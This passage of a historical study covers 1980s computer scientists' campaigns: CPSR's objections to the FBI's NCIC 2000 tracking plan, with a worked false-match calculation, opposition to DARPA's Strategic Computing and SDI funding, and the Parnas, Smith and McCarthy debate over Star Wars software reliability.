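The FBI's National Crime Information Center (NCIC) was a nationwide network that police already used to look up wanted and missing people, stolen vehicles and criminal records. OTA's *A Preliminary Assessment of the National Crime Information Center*, written for Congress in 1978, included a section headed "The Dossier Society". In the late 1980s the FBI was planning a larger successor, NCIC 2000. By then CPSR, which computer scientists had founded because of the danger of nuclear war, had also taken up surveillance.

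CPSR came to the subject partly by accident. According to Finn and DuPont, CPSR's executive director, Gary Chapman, recalled that he and a colleague had wanted more variety in the newsletter in the mid-1980s and had received good articles on civil liberties. CPSR's Computing and Civil Liberties group then took up the FBI's plan. Eric Roberts, CPSR's president in 1991, dated its report on the system to 1988, and the group testified before a House subcommittee in 1989.

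CPSR argued that the system threatened privacy, and that it was too unreliable and might produce false matches, mistaking one person for another. The reliability argument predates the review, going back at least to a 1986 article. It used the approach CPSR had developed against military software, in which computer scientists explained to the public what computers could not be trusted to do.

The FBI also proposed a tracking facility to monitor people's movements, even if they had not been charged with a crime. Government Technology's *States Gearing up for NCIC 2000* described an officer who stops a car from another state and sends its licence number to the network from the roadside. Such an enquiry links a car, and often a named person, to a place and time. If the system kept these enquiries and passed them on, routine police checks would create a record of where people had travelled.

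The FBI gave up the tracking facility but kept NCIC. Finn and DuPont write in their main text that the FBI "dropped NCIC" because of CPSR's analysis, but in the letter they quote in a note, Roberts wrote only that CPSR's report had received public credit for the FBI's decision to drop the tracking proposal. In August 1991, GAO's *ADP Procurement* (1991) assessed the risks of the FBI's planned purchase of NCIC 2000 and found strong support for it among users. GAO's *National Crime Information Center* (1993) counted more than 24 million records in the existing system and more than 19,000 agencies with access to it.

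NCIC 2000 went into service on 11 July 1999. It promptly knocked the FBI's background-check system offline until the next day (Dat' 1999, *After initial miscue, the FBI makes a go of new crime net*).

### How false matches multiply

A calculation shows why CPSR worried about false matches. Its figures are illustrative, except the number of agencies, which is GAO's count for 1993, rounded down.

Suppose the database lists 500,000 wanted people, and an innocent person has one chance in 100 million of resembling any particular entry closely enough, by name and date of birth, for the computer to report a match. Each enquiry compares the person with all 500,000 entries, so the chance of a false match somewhere in the list is about 500,000 divided by 100 million, or 0.5 per cent.

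Now suppose that each of 19,000 agencies checks ten people a day, or 190,000 in all, and that one person in 1,000 is wanted. If the system finds every wanted person, it reports 190 correct matches. It also wrongly reports 0.5 per cent of the other 189,810 people, or about 949, so five out of six people it names are not wanted. If officers held everyone the system named, they would wrongly hold about 346,000 people in a year.

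| Chance of a false match per check | Innocent people matched per day | Wanted people matched per day | Share of matches that are wrong | Innocent people matched per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,898 | 190 | 91% | 693,000 |
| 0.5% | 949 | 190 | 83% | 346,000 |
| 0.1% | 190 | 190 | 50% | 69,000 |
| 0.01% | 19 | 190 | 9% | 6,900 |

If *f* is the chance that an innocent person is falsely matched and *w* is the proportion of people who are wanted, the share of matches that are wrong is *f*(1 − *w*) / [*f*(1 − *w*) + *w*]. Most matches are wrong when *f* is larger than roughly *w*. A system that is right about 99.5 per cent of innocent people can still be wrong about most of the people it names, because there are far more innocent people than wanted ones.

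Doubling the list to a million names raises the chance of a false match to 1 per cent, so twice as many innocent people face an officer who thinks they are fugitives. This is true even if the longer list also catches twice as many wanted people and the share of wrong matches hardly changes.

Before arresting anyone, officers can compare descriptions or call the agency that entered the record. Many false matches would then only delay the driver at the roadside. These precautions help less when the record itself is wrong. If 1 per cent of the entries were warrants that a court had since withdrawn, 5,000 people would risk arrest each time an officer checked their names, however accurately the computer matched them.

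### The two receptions compared

CPSR obtained a change to a government system, while Weizenbaum seems to have changed nobody's research. The feature that the FBI gave up, the tracking facility, was the one most open to an objection like Weizenbaum's, which concerned purpose rather than reliability. Better data would reduce false matches, but a tracking facility that never made a mistake would be more intrusive than one that kept losing people. Roberts, too, stressed whom the FBI could watch and did not mention errors. The two outcomes therefore don't show that objections about reliability succeed where objections about purpose fail.

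CPSR's reputation on reliability may still have mattered, since it gave computer scientists a reason to appear before a subcommittee. How much it mattered is uncertain, because the evidence for CPSR's influence is a letter from its own president, who did not explain the FBI's reasons.

Other differences between the cases probably mattered at least as much. Weizenbaum asked researchers to give up a whole line of work that might have many uses. CPSR opposed only the tracking feature, which the FBI could drop and still give police departments the larger database they wanted. CPSR also made its case to Congress, which had power over the FBI. Weizenbaum addressed his colleagues, many of whom depended on the same Defense Department money as the research he criticised. He had also insulted several of them by name, and Buchanan and Lederberg both complained about it.

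Reliability arguments also did not address one of Weizenbaum's main worries. GAO told Congress in 1993 that NCIC was vulnerable to misuse by people with authorized access, and called for legislation to deter it. A more reliable system with more accurate records would only help a dishonest officer who looks someone up for private reasons.

CPSR's founders doubted that civil liberties were their subject. In 1991 Terry Winograd, a Stanford computer scientist, complained that lawyers were producing most of CPSR's civil liberties work and that their arguments were "legal and social ones, not technical ones". He thought his professional knowledge had little to do with them. Severo Ornstein, who had helped to start the group, could not see how CPSR's expertise qualified it to comment on most of the underlying problems. Their view was close to Denning's rule of expertise at ACM. Winograd suggested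 splitting CPSR into one organisation for civil liberties and another for a "left-wing computer-professional community".

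## Military money: Strategic Computing, CPSR and the Star Wars pledge

Winograd and Ornstein were holding CPSR to a standard from its first years, when it focused on nuclear war and its members agreed to speak in public mainly about computers. Ornstein had started his career on SAGE, a computer network for directing American air defences. In October 1981 he and other researchers at Xerox set up the mailing list that grew into CPSR. Stanford researchers and local activists joined them, and they chose the group's name at a meeting in June 1982. They incorporated in March 1983, two weeks before Reagan announced SDI, according to *Strategic Computing*, Roland and Shiman's (2002) history of the DARPA plan of that name.

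Xerox was a good place to begin. Early members told Finn and DuPont that managers did not support their activism but never threatened anyone over it. People in the field also knew the laboratory as a place to do computer research without the usual pressure to apply for DARPA money. The ARPANET's rule about official business did not apply to the list as long as it stayed inside the company.

The members modelled CPSR on Physicians for Social Responsibility, an organisation of doctors against nuclear war, copying its local chapters and its way of taking a moral position while speaking as professionals. In August 1982 several of them exchanged messages about why the doctors had been effective and whether "purely" technical expertise could serve political ends. Legal requirements were another reason they focused on explanation. CPSR registered as a non-profit, and its guidelines described its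 work as educational and ruled out lobbying for particular legislation.

Suchman, an anthropologist who studied how people used machines, kept asking whether military computing was wrong or merely unworkable. Brian Cantwell Smith, CPSR's first president, strongly favoured technical arguments, especially about the limits of what computers could do. The group made both moral and technical arguments, but in different places. In the first newsletter, Suchman and John Larson, who ran the Palo Alto chapter, described local meetings as a place to discuss "the underlying morality of technologies designed for global warfare". In public, members were to comment on the part computers played in nuclear weapons. ACM's officers had drawn a similar line to keep moral argument out of their association, whereas CPSR's members kept it for discussion among themselves.

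CPSR's members did not always limit themselves to technical arguments. The statement that Smith circulated in 1982 deplored the use of computer scientists' skills for weapons that "contribute less to our security than to our common peril", an objection that accurate software would not answer. An advertisement written for the San Jose Mercury News was closer to what Smith preferred. It warned that a computer failure or a human error could start a nuclear war by accident.

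Like ACM's statement on reliability, the technical approach let people with different politics work together. It also gave CPSR an argument that other peace groups could not make. But members who thought automated weapons were wrong in themselves were now relying on an argument that held only as long as the software was unreliable.

McCarthy, Weizenbaum's old opponent, had a different idea of what responsibility required. In a note headed *Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility* (1984), he proposed an organisation of that name that would look for ways computers could improve society and argue for them. His first project was to end bogus medical and legal degrees, using databases that recorded age, sex, eye colour and maybe fingerprints.

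### The critique of Strategic Computing

Ornstein, Smith and Suchman published their critique of DARPA's plan in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1984. Edmund Berkeley then put an assessment of the plan by the same three on the cover of *Computers and People* (1985), alongside his own article on the social responsibility of computer scientists.

They argued that AI systems, like all computer systems, may act inappropriately in situations that nobody anticipated. Programmers write rules for the cases they can think of and test the program on those, but in a war the enemy looks for cases the programmers missed. The three called this a fundamental limit on reliability and concluded that nobody should use such systems to make decisions "in situations of potentially devastating consequence".

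DARPA had started from the same kind of failure, in its story of the radar that lost four aircraft, but its planners wanted machines intelligent enough to adapt, while CPSR's leaders wanted people to keep making the decisions. They disagreed about whether AI would help a system handle surprises or give it more ways to fail.

The evidence of the time favoured CPSR. AI's best products were expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, and they worked in narrow, predictable fields such as repairing cars. DARPA's self-driving vehicle would have needed about 6,500 rules, running at 7,000 rules a second. According to Roland and Shiman, existing systems had about 2,000 rules and ran at 50 to 100 a second, so the vehicle's software had to be at least 70 times as fast. Ornstein, Smith and Suchman's more fundamental objection concerned unforeseen situations, and it would still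 hold even if faster hardware solved the speed problem.

Their conclusion applied well to battle management, but less well to a pilot's associate, which would advise a human who still flew the aircraft. Other CPSR criticism went further. Members spoke of "killer robots" and asked whether the Army's vehicle, officially for reconnaissance, would soon become a robot tank. They also asked who would write its rules for opening fire, and how it would recognise friendly troops or children. They argued that because the military projects drove the whole plan, a researcher who worked only on chips or theories of cognition would still be helping to build such machines. Their objection to the machines' purpose included an objection to their reliability, since they thought the machines evil both for killing and for killing without human direction.

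The worry about robot tanks had some basis. Gary Chapman, CPSR's director, showed David Beers (1987), a journalist writing for the magazine *Image*, a publicity photograph of an experimental Grumman vehicle. It had two barrels and a video eye that, according to the caption, could find targets and tell friend from enemy. Grumman's representatives said a human controller, connected by three kilometres of optical fibre, could override it. The vehicle was not one of DARPA's three projects. Chapman believed the Geneva Conventions already banned weapons of this kind, and he planned to take the case to the United Nations and the World Court.

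Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, made the critics more suspicious. At a hearing on missile defence, Senators Paul Tsongas and Joseph Biden asked him how long a president would have to decide whether to fire at missiles that had just been launched. Cooper dismissed the question as hypothetical and complained that Biden was making the hearing a "carnival". Biden replied that he did not want the programme "in the hands of a man like you", and CPSR's members did not want Strategic Computing in his hands either. They did not know that Cooper was also sceptical of SDI. He doubted that its technologies would succeed in his lifetime, and according to Roland and Shiman he moved as many of them as he could from DARPA to the new SDI office.

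The hearing also encouraged people to confuse Strategic Computing with Star Wars, which had a similar official name and began in the same year. Some critics suspected DARPA of hiding part of the cost of Star Wars in Strategic Computing. The confusion probably brought CPSR more attention than Strategic Computing's vehicle and cockpit assistant could have. It also tied the group's criticism of Strategic Computing to the fear of nuclear war, and as the two programmes diverged, concern about Strategic Computing subsided.

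### Why most researchers took the money

DARPA's officials described the programme differently to different audiences. Robert Kahn, who ran the agency's computing office, had conceived it to develop chips, computer designs and AI together, with military uses to follow. Cooper thought Congress would not pay for that. In September 1983, while Kahn was in hospital, Cooper had Lynn Conway rewrite the plan around its military projects. Conway had arrived a month earlier from Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory, where CPSR began. Kahn thought the new version "inflammatory" and refused to put his name to it.

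When they spoke to researchers, the officials put laboratories and basic technology first, competition with Japan second, and products for the armed forces last. They stressed the military projects to the Pentagon, while in Congress the argument about Japan did the most to win support for the programme. A computer scientist could therefore read the plan as a research grant, while CPSR's members read it as a weapons programme, and parts of the plan supported each reading.

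In a news report that circulated on the network, Schwartz described Pentagon officials telling Congress that men and computers would work as "collaborators in the control of complex weapon systems", and that the side with the better technology would win. If they were right, refusing to do the research could leave the country weaker. But this argument assumed that the systems would work, which was the point in dispute.

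Mark Stefik, who also worked at Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory, defended the programme in *Strategic Computing at DARPA* (Stefik, 1985), published in *Communications of the ACM*. He placed the programme in the history of an agency that existed to do research on military problems. Most of DARPA's budget had always gone to weapons and aerospace, and computer science had received about 10 per cent. Stefik conceded that the schedule was perhaps too tight and that parts of the programme had problems of definition, but judged it "basically sound". Finn and DuPont write that supporters like him saw a chance to change computer science research for generations, which CPSR feared.

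Jon Jacky, who wrote a chapter on the programme for a CPSR book in 1987, was harsher about its supporters in the field. In *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, a later introduction to his writings of those years, he accuses them of "rationalizations, evasions, and misdirections". Jacky was a committed opponent, and his description does not fit someone who admitted the programme's faults in the profession's main magazine.

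Most researchers probably had a plainer motive, which was that the programme brought new money. DARPA left its existing computing budget alone and added Strategic Computing on top, so nobody lost a grant to pay for it. Roland and Shiman found that computer scientists doubted the programme's claims but regarded them as DARPA's problem, and worried more that the established centres would get most of the funds. Thompson explained how a computer scientist could support any large military research programme, even one he expected to fail. Such programmes would almost certainly not deliver what Congress had been promised, he wrote, but they would produce some science, some funding for the field and perhaps something useful to civilians.

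The conditions attached to the money weaken the argument that it was good for basic research. Fred Weingarten, who was directing a study of AI research for the Office of Technology Assessment, told Beers that many AI designers said they could no longer do long-term work and had to take on short-term military projects. Thompson reported that Strategic Computing contracts were the first he knew of to enforce a rule that researchers submit papers to their sponsor thirty to ninety days before publication. In August 1985 the director of SDI announced that university researchers could publish a paper only after his officials had checked its subject for sensitive matter. Universities had some power to refuse. When DARPA asked academic chip designers in 1981 to keep foreigners away from their equipment, Caltech agreed, but Berkeley, Stanford and MIT did not.

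Technical doubts also came from people with far more influence in Washington than CPSR had. In 1984 Lederberg, who had reviewed Weizenbaum's book eight years before, led a Defense Science Board task force. Its members included Frederick Brooks, who had led the software work on IBM's System/360 computers, and Robert Everett, president of the MITRE Corporation and a veteran of SAGE. Both thought AI less ready than DARPA supposed. Brooks feared "wasting a generation of our brightest young scientists" on problems that were not yet ready to be solved. The board printed their dissent deep in a favourable report, a year after the programme had begun, and the dissent changed little. CPSR's opposition, meanwhile, made the programme more credible in the Pentagon. Roland and Shiman write that officers, like CPSR, saw walking war machines in the plan, but the officers liked the idea.

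### Refusing the money, and what it cost

Supporters of the programme could add that nobody had to take part. Some computer scientists had already decided not to. Benjamin Kuipers, a former graduate student of Minsky's, worked on how a robot could use its sensors to map its surroundings. According to the Swarthmore College Bulletin, he realised after a postdoctoral year on DARPA money that the only likely sponsors for this work wanted it for cruise missiles, and he resolved never to accept military funds again.

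Kuipers refused harmless projects too. He told Trinity News, a student newspaper in Dublin, that military agencies certainly paid for some virtuous research, but that "a testimony has to be clear and visible to be useful". If he had taken money for good projects only, outsiders would have had to study each grant to know where he stood. He thought the clearer message was worth giving up those projects.

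Winograd had earlier belonged to Computer People for Peace. He wrote about military funding in 1984, and Finn and DuPont cite him among the members with antiwar roots for whom DARPA's plan to put AI into weapons raised difficult questions. Suchman told Beers that taking military money had always been against her principles and that she did not want to "legitimize the current structure of things". Yet she was then working on a project that DARPA partly funded, and it bothered her even though the work was too abstract to have any immediate use in weapons.

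Refusing military money could also draw moral criticism. William Thurston, a mathematician at Princeton, wanted money for computing so that he could stop spending much of his time looking after the machines. In *Military funding in mathematics*, a letter to fellow mathematicians, Thurston (1987) reported that people kept offering him military funds, and that more than one person had criticised him on ethical grounds for declining.

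CPSR itself met resistance early. In 1983 the organisers of the National Computer Conference refused it space for a booth, even though its message was more technical than that of Computer People for Peace. Police had escorted that group off the floor of the conference's predecessor, a trade show in Atlantic City, in 1970.

Finn and DuPont also write that some CPSR members lost opportunities because of the reach of military funding, but describe no individual cases. Beers recounts one ambiguous case in detail. Pierre Blais, a Canadian who had won a Bronze Star with the American army in Vietnam, helped to build a system for sorting the CIA's incoming messages. In November 1984 he made speeches against the agency's mining of Nicaragua's harbour. He took a lie-detector test the next month and lost his security clearance soon afterwards. Blais claimed that a security officer had called him too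 much "a person of his own mind", and the CIA would not comment.

Blais moved to Teknowledge, an AI company in Palo Alto, partly because its charter said nobody could be required to work on a weapons contract. Someone at the firm then warned him not to mention the clause to outsiders, since Teknowledge might lose government business. Blais found that three of its leading experts were working on a battle management system for the Pentagon. The company dismissed him in July 1986 for unsatisfactory work, and he did not dispute that judgment. He had also sent every employee a message condemning Congress's vote for military aid to the Nicaraguan rebels, and had shouted at a colleague who supported it. The loss of his clearance may well have been a penalty for his politics, but his dismissal from Teknowledge is weak evidence of one.

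When he looked for another job, every AI company that interviewed him was receiving DARPA money, which ruled it out for him. He ended up at a small start-up in Santa Cruz, where he worked for two months without pay. Its president, Katherine Kelly, had founded the local CPSR chapter, and the firm filed away any order from a buyer with military connections. A researcher at Berkeley or Xerox could refuse a grant and keep his salary, but an engineer who wanted to avoid military money often had to turn down a job at an AI company altogether.

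Some engineers tried to change their employers instead. At another leading AI firm, a 26-year-old engineer and fifteen colleagues met senior managers after the company won part of an Army battle management contract. They asked that employees have a say before the firm bid for Pentagon work, that no more AI designers receive security clearances, and that anyone deciding whether to join a military project first hear colleagues' arguments. They expected the managers to agree because people with their skills were hard to replace.

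In universities, studying the question could also hold back a career. *Computing, research, and war*, a *Communications of the ACM* article by a group who taught a course on military computing at the University of California, Irvine, in 1987, described colleagues who had trouble finding jobs or winning promotion because their departments did not regard such work as mainstream computer science. The group had a stake in this complaint. They did not ask everyone to refuse military support, though they thought some people were justified in doing so. They wanted the subject to be openly debated and taught.

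### The Star Wars pledge

By 1985, university scientists were receiving invitations to apply for SDI money. Faculty at Cornell and the University of Illinois wrote a pledge to refuse the money and circulated the pledge nationally in departments of physical science, engineering and computer science. *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (Thomsen 2018), a teaching case on research ethics, reproduces the full pledge.

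The signers began by calling the programme "ill-conceived and dangerous", and their main argument covered both complete and partial defences. A defence reliable enough to protect the American population was "not technically feasible". A more limited one would push both countries to build more offensive missiles and to race each other in defences, and it would endanger arms control. A defence that stopped 99 per cent of 5,000 warheads, for example, would still let 50 through. That would not protect the cities, but it might make an opponent doubt his ability to retaliate. The signers needed both the objection about reliability and the objection about purpose, because a supporter could answer the first alone by settling for a partial defence and the second alone by promising a complete one.

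The signers also made two arguments about universities. The first was that SDI money was more likely than other funds to restrict academic freedom, since officials openly conceded that they might classify any successful project. The second was that a researcher who disliked the programme but took its money would still lend it his institution's name, at a time when its managers wanted prestigious universities to help win over Congress. The second argument answered the reasoning Thompson described, in which scientists accept money for a project they expect to fail and do some useful research with it. The signers promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds" and invited others to join them.

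In October 1986 the Christian Science Monitor reported that, by the organisers' count, nearly 7,000 faculty members and graduate students had signed the pledge, including almost 60 per cent of the combined faculties of twenty leading physics departments. The newspaper gave no comparable figure for computer scientists.

The number of signatures is better evidence of opinion than of sacrifice. The American Physical Society's *Interface with the Public*, a set of teaching materials on research ethics, describes a new graduate student who lives on an adviser's National Science Foundation grant and would not have sought SDI money anyway. Such a student gives up nothing by signing. The materials also point out that anyone who only wanted to avoid the money could have done so quietly, so the pledge was mainly a message to Congress and the public.

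### The Berkeley statement

In late 1985 Thompson, then an assistant professor, circulated a shorter version of the national pledge among his computer science colleagues at Berkeley. It survives as *Statement on Star Wars, UC Berkeley CS Division, 1985*. Much of the wording matches the pledge, including the passage on the arms race. Thompson's version called the programme "technically dubious and politically unwise" and objected to its enormous expense. It limited the claim about a population defence to "the foreseeable future", which made the claim easier to defend, and left out the arguments about classified research and about lending a university's name.

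Eight people signed: Thompson, Eugene Lawler, Manuel Blum, Richard Karp, Denis Baggi, Domenico Ferrari, Arthur Gill and Pat Grosh. That year Karp, a theorist of algorithms, won ACM's Turing Award, the field's highest honour. Blum won it ten years later. The signers said that "as working scientists" they would not apply for or accept support from the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization.

The pledge's signers refused money only from the SDI office. They could still take grants from DARPA, the Navy or the Air Force, and the statement did not mention Strategic Computing. The pledge was therefore much easier to keep than Weizenbaum's demand that AI researchers abandon speech recognition, or Kuipers's rule against all military money. It still had a financial cost for some signers. At about the same time, most of Berkeley's theorists had their civilian grants cut by 15 per cent, which Thompson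 read as a message that even theoretical researchers must apply to the Defense Department. He expected SDI to pay for software research and a little theory.

The eight Berkeley signers, all computer scientists, wrote as scientists in general, giving their opinions on missile defence and arms control. Their statement does not discuss programs, testing or battle management, though software was the part of SDI on which they could speak with most authority. David Parnas, a software engineer who had resigned from an SDI advisory panel that year, was making the software case against SDI in detail.

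Others followed with petitions of their own, including one at AT&T in March 1986.

### Speaking as scientists

Supporters of missile defence answered with their own statement, which came out of a seminar the Global Foundation held in Washington on 9 and 10 November 1985. Scientists and laymen both signed it. They supported research to find out whether a defence was feasible, which was a stronger position than claiming that it was. They argued that even an imperfect defence, if effective enough, could make an attack less likely, and that the danger of an accidental launch was growing. They also found defence "morally preferable" to a standoff in which each side could only threaten the other. The pledge's signers could answer the call for research only by saying that they already knew enough about the result and that the programme was doing harm in the meantime.

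Both groups mixed technical and moral claims. Jay Orear, a member of the American Physical Society, proposed a narrower statement in a letter to Physics Today. He wanted the society's council to warn the public that no amount of money could make nuclear weapons obsolete while the Soviet Union stayed in the arms race, and to call any claim to the contrary a "scientific hoax". The statement contained no moral argument or pledge, but it depended on what the Soviet government would do, which physicists had no special ability to predict.

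Thomsen worries that if scientists blur the difference between scientific and political opinions, the public may stop trusting their technical advice. He also notes that engineers' codes of ethics put public safety first, so a signer might have had a duty to speak. He does not demand that every signer be an expert, because scientists constantly rely on each other's results, but he expects signers to have read several papers and considered more than one view. By that standard, the pledge's weak point is its list of political predictions, because a physicist could check the claim about a perfect defence with colleagues but not the claim that a partial one would wreck arms control.

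In *Discursive Choices*, the sociologist Rebecca Slayton (2007) treats the boycott as a social movement whose members crossed the boundary between science and politics through their choice of language. She argues that this language both gave them power and limited them, whereas earlier research on experts and the public had assumed that a way of speaking does one or the other. The boycotters' language helped them challenge how universities did research for the military, but it also shaped their new identity as protesters to suit the institutions they already belonged to.

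The wording of the pledge supports this reading. By signing as "working scientists and engineers", people with no official position gained a hearing that 7,000 ordinary citizens would not have had. Signing that way also meant they had to sound like scientists. They opened with feasibility, reasoned in steps, and promised to decline grants, which a professor can do without breaking a rule or leaving the job. Gieryn's anatomists had drawn a boundary around science to keep other people out, and the boycotters needed that boundary too, because their politics carried weight only if the public believed they normally kept to science.

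The boycott's effect on SDI is hard to measure. In February 1987, Beers reported a projection that the programme's research budget would reach $10 billion a year by 1991. Finn and DuPont give a total of $22 billion for its eight years, an average of less than $3 billion a year. But Congress had other reasons to spend less, including the cost and its own advisers' doubts, and the money that signers turned down was available to any laboratory that wanted it.

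## Whether Star Wars software could work, and whether that was a question for computer science

In May 1985 the Pentagon's Strategic Defense Initiative Organization asked David Parnas to join an advisory panel on computing for battle management. Parnas (1988) recalled in his chapter *SDI: A Violation of Professional Responsibility* that the fee was $1,000 a day. He taught computer science at the University of Victoria in British Columbia, held a secret clearance, and had helped to develop the battle software for the Navy's A-7 aircraft. He went to the panel's first meeting and resigned on 28 June with a letter and eight short essays. A New York Times story, *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (Mohr 1985), quoted his reply to Reagan's request for a way to make nuclear weapons obsolete: "we have no technological magic that will accomplish that".

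Jacky had already questioned the software in The Atlantic that June, and Herbert Lin, a research fellow at MIT, made a similar case in several magazines, including Scientific American's *The Development of Software for Ballistic-Missile Defense* that December. But Parnas was hard to dismiss as an opponent of the military, because he had never objected to defence work and said that his conclusions did not rest on politics.

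*American Scientist* published the essays in September, and ACM's *Software Engineering Notes* reprinted them in October as *Software aspects of strategic defense systems* (Parnas, 1985). *Communications of the ACM* ran them in December as a report in its pages on computer risks, whereas it labeled Thompson's case against military funding an opinion. The difference fits ACM's 1984 resolution on reliability. The essays also reached the White House, where Jack Matlock handled Soviet affairs for the National Security Council. The Ronald Reagan Library's *Matlock Chron (Approved/Disapproved) September 1985 (3/6)* lists them, with the letter, among his papers.

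### Why Parnas thought nobody could trust the software

If a bridge holds loads of 10 and 20 tonnes, an engineer can assume that it will hold 15, because a small change in load causes a small change in strain. Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, attributed the reliability of older kinds of engineering to this property. Systems described by continuous functions have no hidden surprises as long as their parts stay within their normal range. Software lacks this property because a program makes yes-or-no decisions, and a tiny change in the input can send it down a different path.

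Computer chips also work in discrete steps, but manufacturers build them from many copies of a few small circuits and can test each circuit completely. Programs seldom contain this kind of repetition. If a program's behaviour depends on 40 independent yes-or-no conditions, those conditions can combine in about 1.1 trillion ways, and testing a million combinations a second would take 13 days. With 60 conditions, the same test would take more than 36,000 years.

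Dividing a program into small parts lets a person check each part, but the parts interact in more ways than anyone can keep in mind. Programmers therefore work by trial and error. They test a program, correct the errors they find, and release it when new errors turn up slowly enough for managers to accept, after which users find more. Parnas described debugging notes on the walls of trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam, and programmers who travelled to Navy ships by helicopter to make corrections. He thought software became reliable only through such repairs.

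SDI would have allowed almost none of this. Software that aims weapons must assume things about its targets, such as how they move and how they look to a sensor. SDI's designers would have had to guess these things about Soviet warheads and decoys, and the Soviet Union could have changed them on the day of the attack. The designers also could not have known which of SDI's own computers, sensors and communication links would survive. Programs with strict deadlines often run on a timetable worked out for the heaviest possible load, but the Soviet Union would have chosen the load on SDI's software.

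A realistic test of the software would have required a nuclear attack. Parnas pointed out that even a minor change to an aircraft's software went through ground tests and then flight tests under near-battle conditions, and that errors still showed up in combat. An attack on the United States might last 30 minutes, too short for anyone to find and correct a fault.

Engineers can sometimes design software to keep working when parts of the system fail. Parnas had seen this succeed only where people could predict the likely failures from experience, where failures were rare and independent of each other, where the computers had spare capacity, and where a missed deadline did no lasting harm. He thought SDI met none of these conditions.

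He then went through the remedies others proposed. He thought new programming languages would bring small gains, because existing languages were no longer the main obstacle. He thought better design methods would help more, but he had seen their limits himself. In 1977 two Navy laboratories asked him to rebuild one of their real-time programs using the methods academics recommended. He expected the project to take two to four years, and in 1985 it was still going on. The methods reduced errors without eliminating them, and they worked best for people who had built a similar system before, which nobody had done for SDI.

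Parnas separated two uses of the term "artificial intelligence". Some people meant any program that solved a problem that used to need human intelligence. He admired the best of this work but found no special techniques in it that would carry over to battle management. Others meant expert systems and similar rule-based programs. He considered these dangerous because programmers kept adding rules for cases the old ones did not cover, until they could not predict what the program would do. Some SDI tasks also had no human experts to copy. Parnas doubted that anyone could reliably tell warheads from decoys by looking at objects in ballistic flight.

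In "automatic programming", a person would write a specification and a computer would write the program. Parnas traced the idea to a 1940s paper by Saul Gorn, who later chaired ACM's committee on social responsibility, and said the phrase had always been a euphemism for programming in a higher-level language than the ones then in use. A computer that wrote programs would still need a correct specification, and nobody could supply one for SDI. Mathematical proofs of correctness needed one too, and those Parnas had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines, while official estimates for SDI were about ten million lines.

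In his last essay, Parnas answered people who expected SDI to fail but wanted its money for good research, an attitude Thompson had also described. He asked whether this was honest but declined to answer, saying he was not an expert on moral questions. He argued instead that the Pentagon spent research money badly, because many officials who chose the projects had neither done successful research nor built large systems. He added that nobody on his former panel had built battle management software and that every member stood to profit if SDI continued.

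Parnas stated his conclusion in a stronger and a weaker form. In his introduction he wrote that many computer scientists believed such systems "cannot be built". His essay on SDI itself ended with the claim that nobody could ever be confident that the builders had succeeded. His evidence supports the weaker claim much better, because an untested program might still work. The weaker claim was also enough for his purpose. Reagan wanted a defence that would let the country stop relying on nuclear missiles, and no government would give up its missiles for software it could not trust.

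### What a proof of correctness proves

The Pentagon answered that the software could be tested by simulation. Commander James Offutt, to whom Parnas addressed his resignation, told Mohr that computers could imitate possible attacks and give the software a realistic test. Brian Cantwell Smith of CPSR had just written a paper explaining what was wrong with this answer, for a meeting of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War that opened in Budapest on the day Parnas resigned.

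*The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) opens with a false alarm on 5 October 1960, when the American early warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The officers who met to assess the threat knew that the system was new and that Khrushchev was in New York, and they did not recommend a counter-attack. The moon had risen, and the radar was picking up its own signals reflected off it. Smith took the story from a book by Edmund Berkeley.

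Smith explained that designers begin a program by forming a model of the part of the world that matters to them. A model for a drug-dispensing system might include a patient's weight and leave out his taste in music. The designers then write a specification, which describes what the program should achieve, and the program itself, which describes how to do it step by step. They write both in terms of the model. A proof of correctness shows that any machine that follows the program will satisfy the specification, but it doesn't show whether the model matches the world.

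The designers of the early-warning radar at Thule left the moon out of their model. Even if they had proved that the program met a specification based on that model, the rising moon would still have set off a false missile warning.

A specification can also fail to say what its writer wants. Smith imagined a program that takes a number and finds two numbers that multiply to give it. Someone proves the program correct, gives it 14, expects 2 and 7, and receives 1 and 14. The answer meets the specification because the writer forgot to exclude 1. If the writer excludes 1, the program may return −1 and −14. Smith thought it "somewhere between misleading and immoral" to call such proofs correctness, and suggested "relative consistency" instead. He still saw some use in them, since people who attempt a proof often discover their own confusions.

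Smith's argument applies to Offutt's simulations. People programming a simulated attack draw on the same kind of model as those programming the defence, so a decoy that nobody has thought of will be missing from both. Smith concluded that simulation could never replace using a program in the real world, and that SDI would, "God willing", never be tested that way.

Smith's paper appeared that year in the newsletter of ACM's group on computers and society. Its argument alone does not single out SDI, because every computer system relies on a partial model, including those that land aircraft, and so does every person who makes a decision. Smith accepted this. He thought that a person with a few seconds to decide whether to annihilate Europe should make people as uneasy as a computer with the same power, and he proposed that arms negotiators look for ways to slow the weapons down. Ordinary systems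 become trustworthy because people watch them fail and then improve them, so the argument needs Parnas's facts about SDI to show why SDI is different.

### McCarthy and the authority of computer science

John McCarthy began drafting a reply to the critics in late July. His notes of 28 July, *Computing for SDI* (1985), include wording from Robert Jastrow, one of SDI's main scientific defenders, and the addresses of a senator and a congressman. Three days later he had a letter ready except for the addressee's name. In it McCarthy (1985) accused the scientists who called the software impossible of "speaking beyond their competence in order to lend support to the anti-SDI cause".

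His counter-example was AT&T's program for electronic telephone switching, which had 50 million lines, five times as many as SDI was expected to need, and 14,000 interconnections, compared with an estimated 4,500 for SDI. He wrote that it had worked well from the moment the company turned it on, although nobody had tested it "in battle". For SDI he recommended computer-checked proofs of parts of the program and simulated attacks more severe than a real one. Smith's objection applies to both remedies, because they depend on somebody having imagined the attack correctly.

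On 26 July the journal Science quoted Anthony Ralston, a former president of ACM, as saying that software problems doomed Star Wars to failure. McCarthy's *Statement on SDI* (1985), a draft dated 7 August, replied to this report. He allowed that computer scientists might be having a controversy, "but it's not about computer science". He argued that no principle of the subject prevents programmers from writing 10 million or 100 million correct lines, and that success depended on a clear plan, good management, enough money and basic feasibility. He concluded that his colleagues had exaggerated the relevance of their technical knowledge to help a cause.

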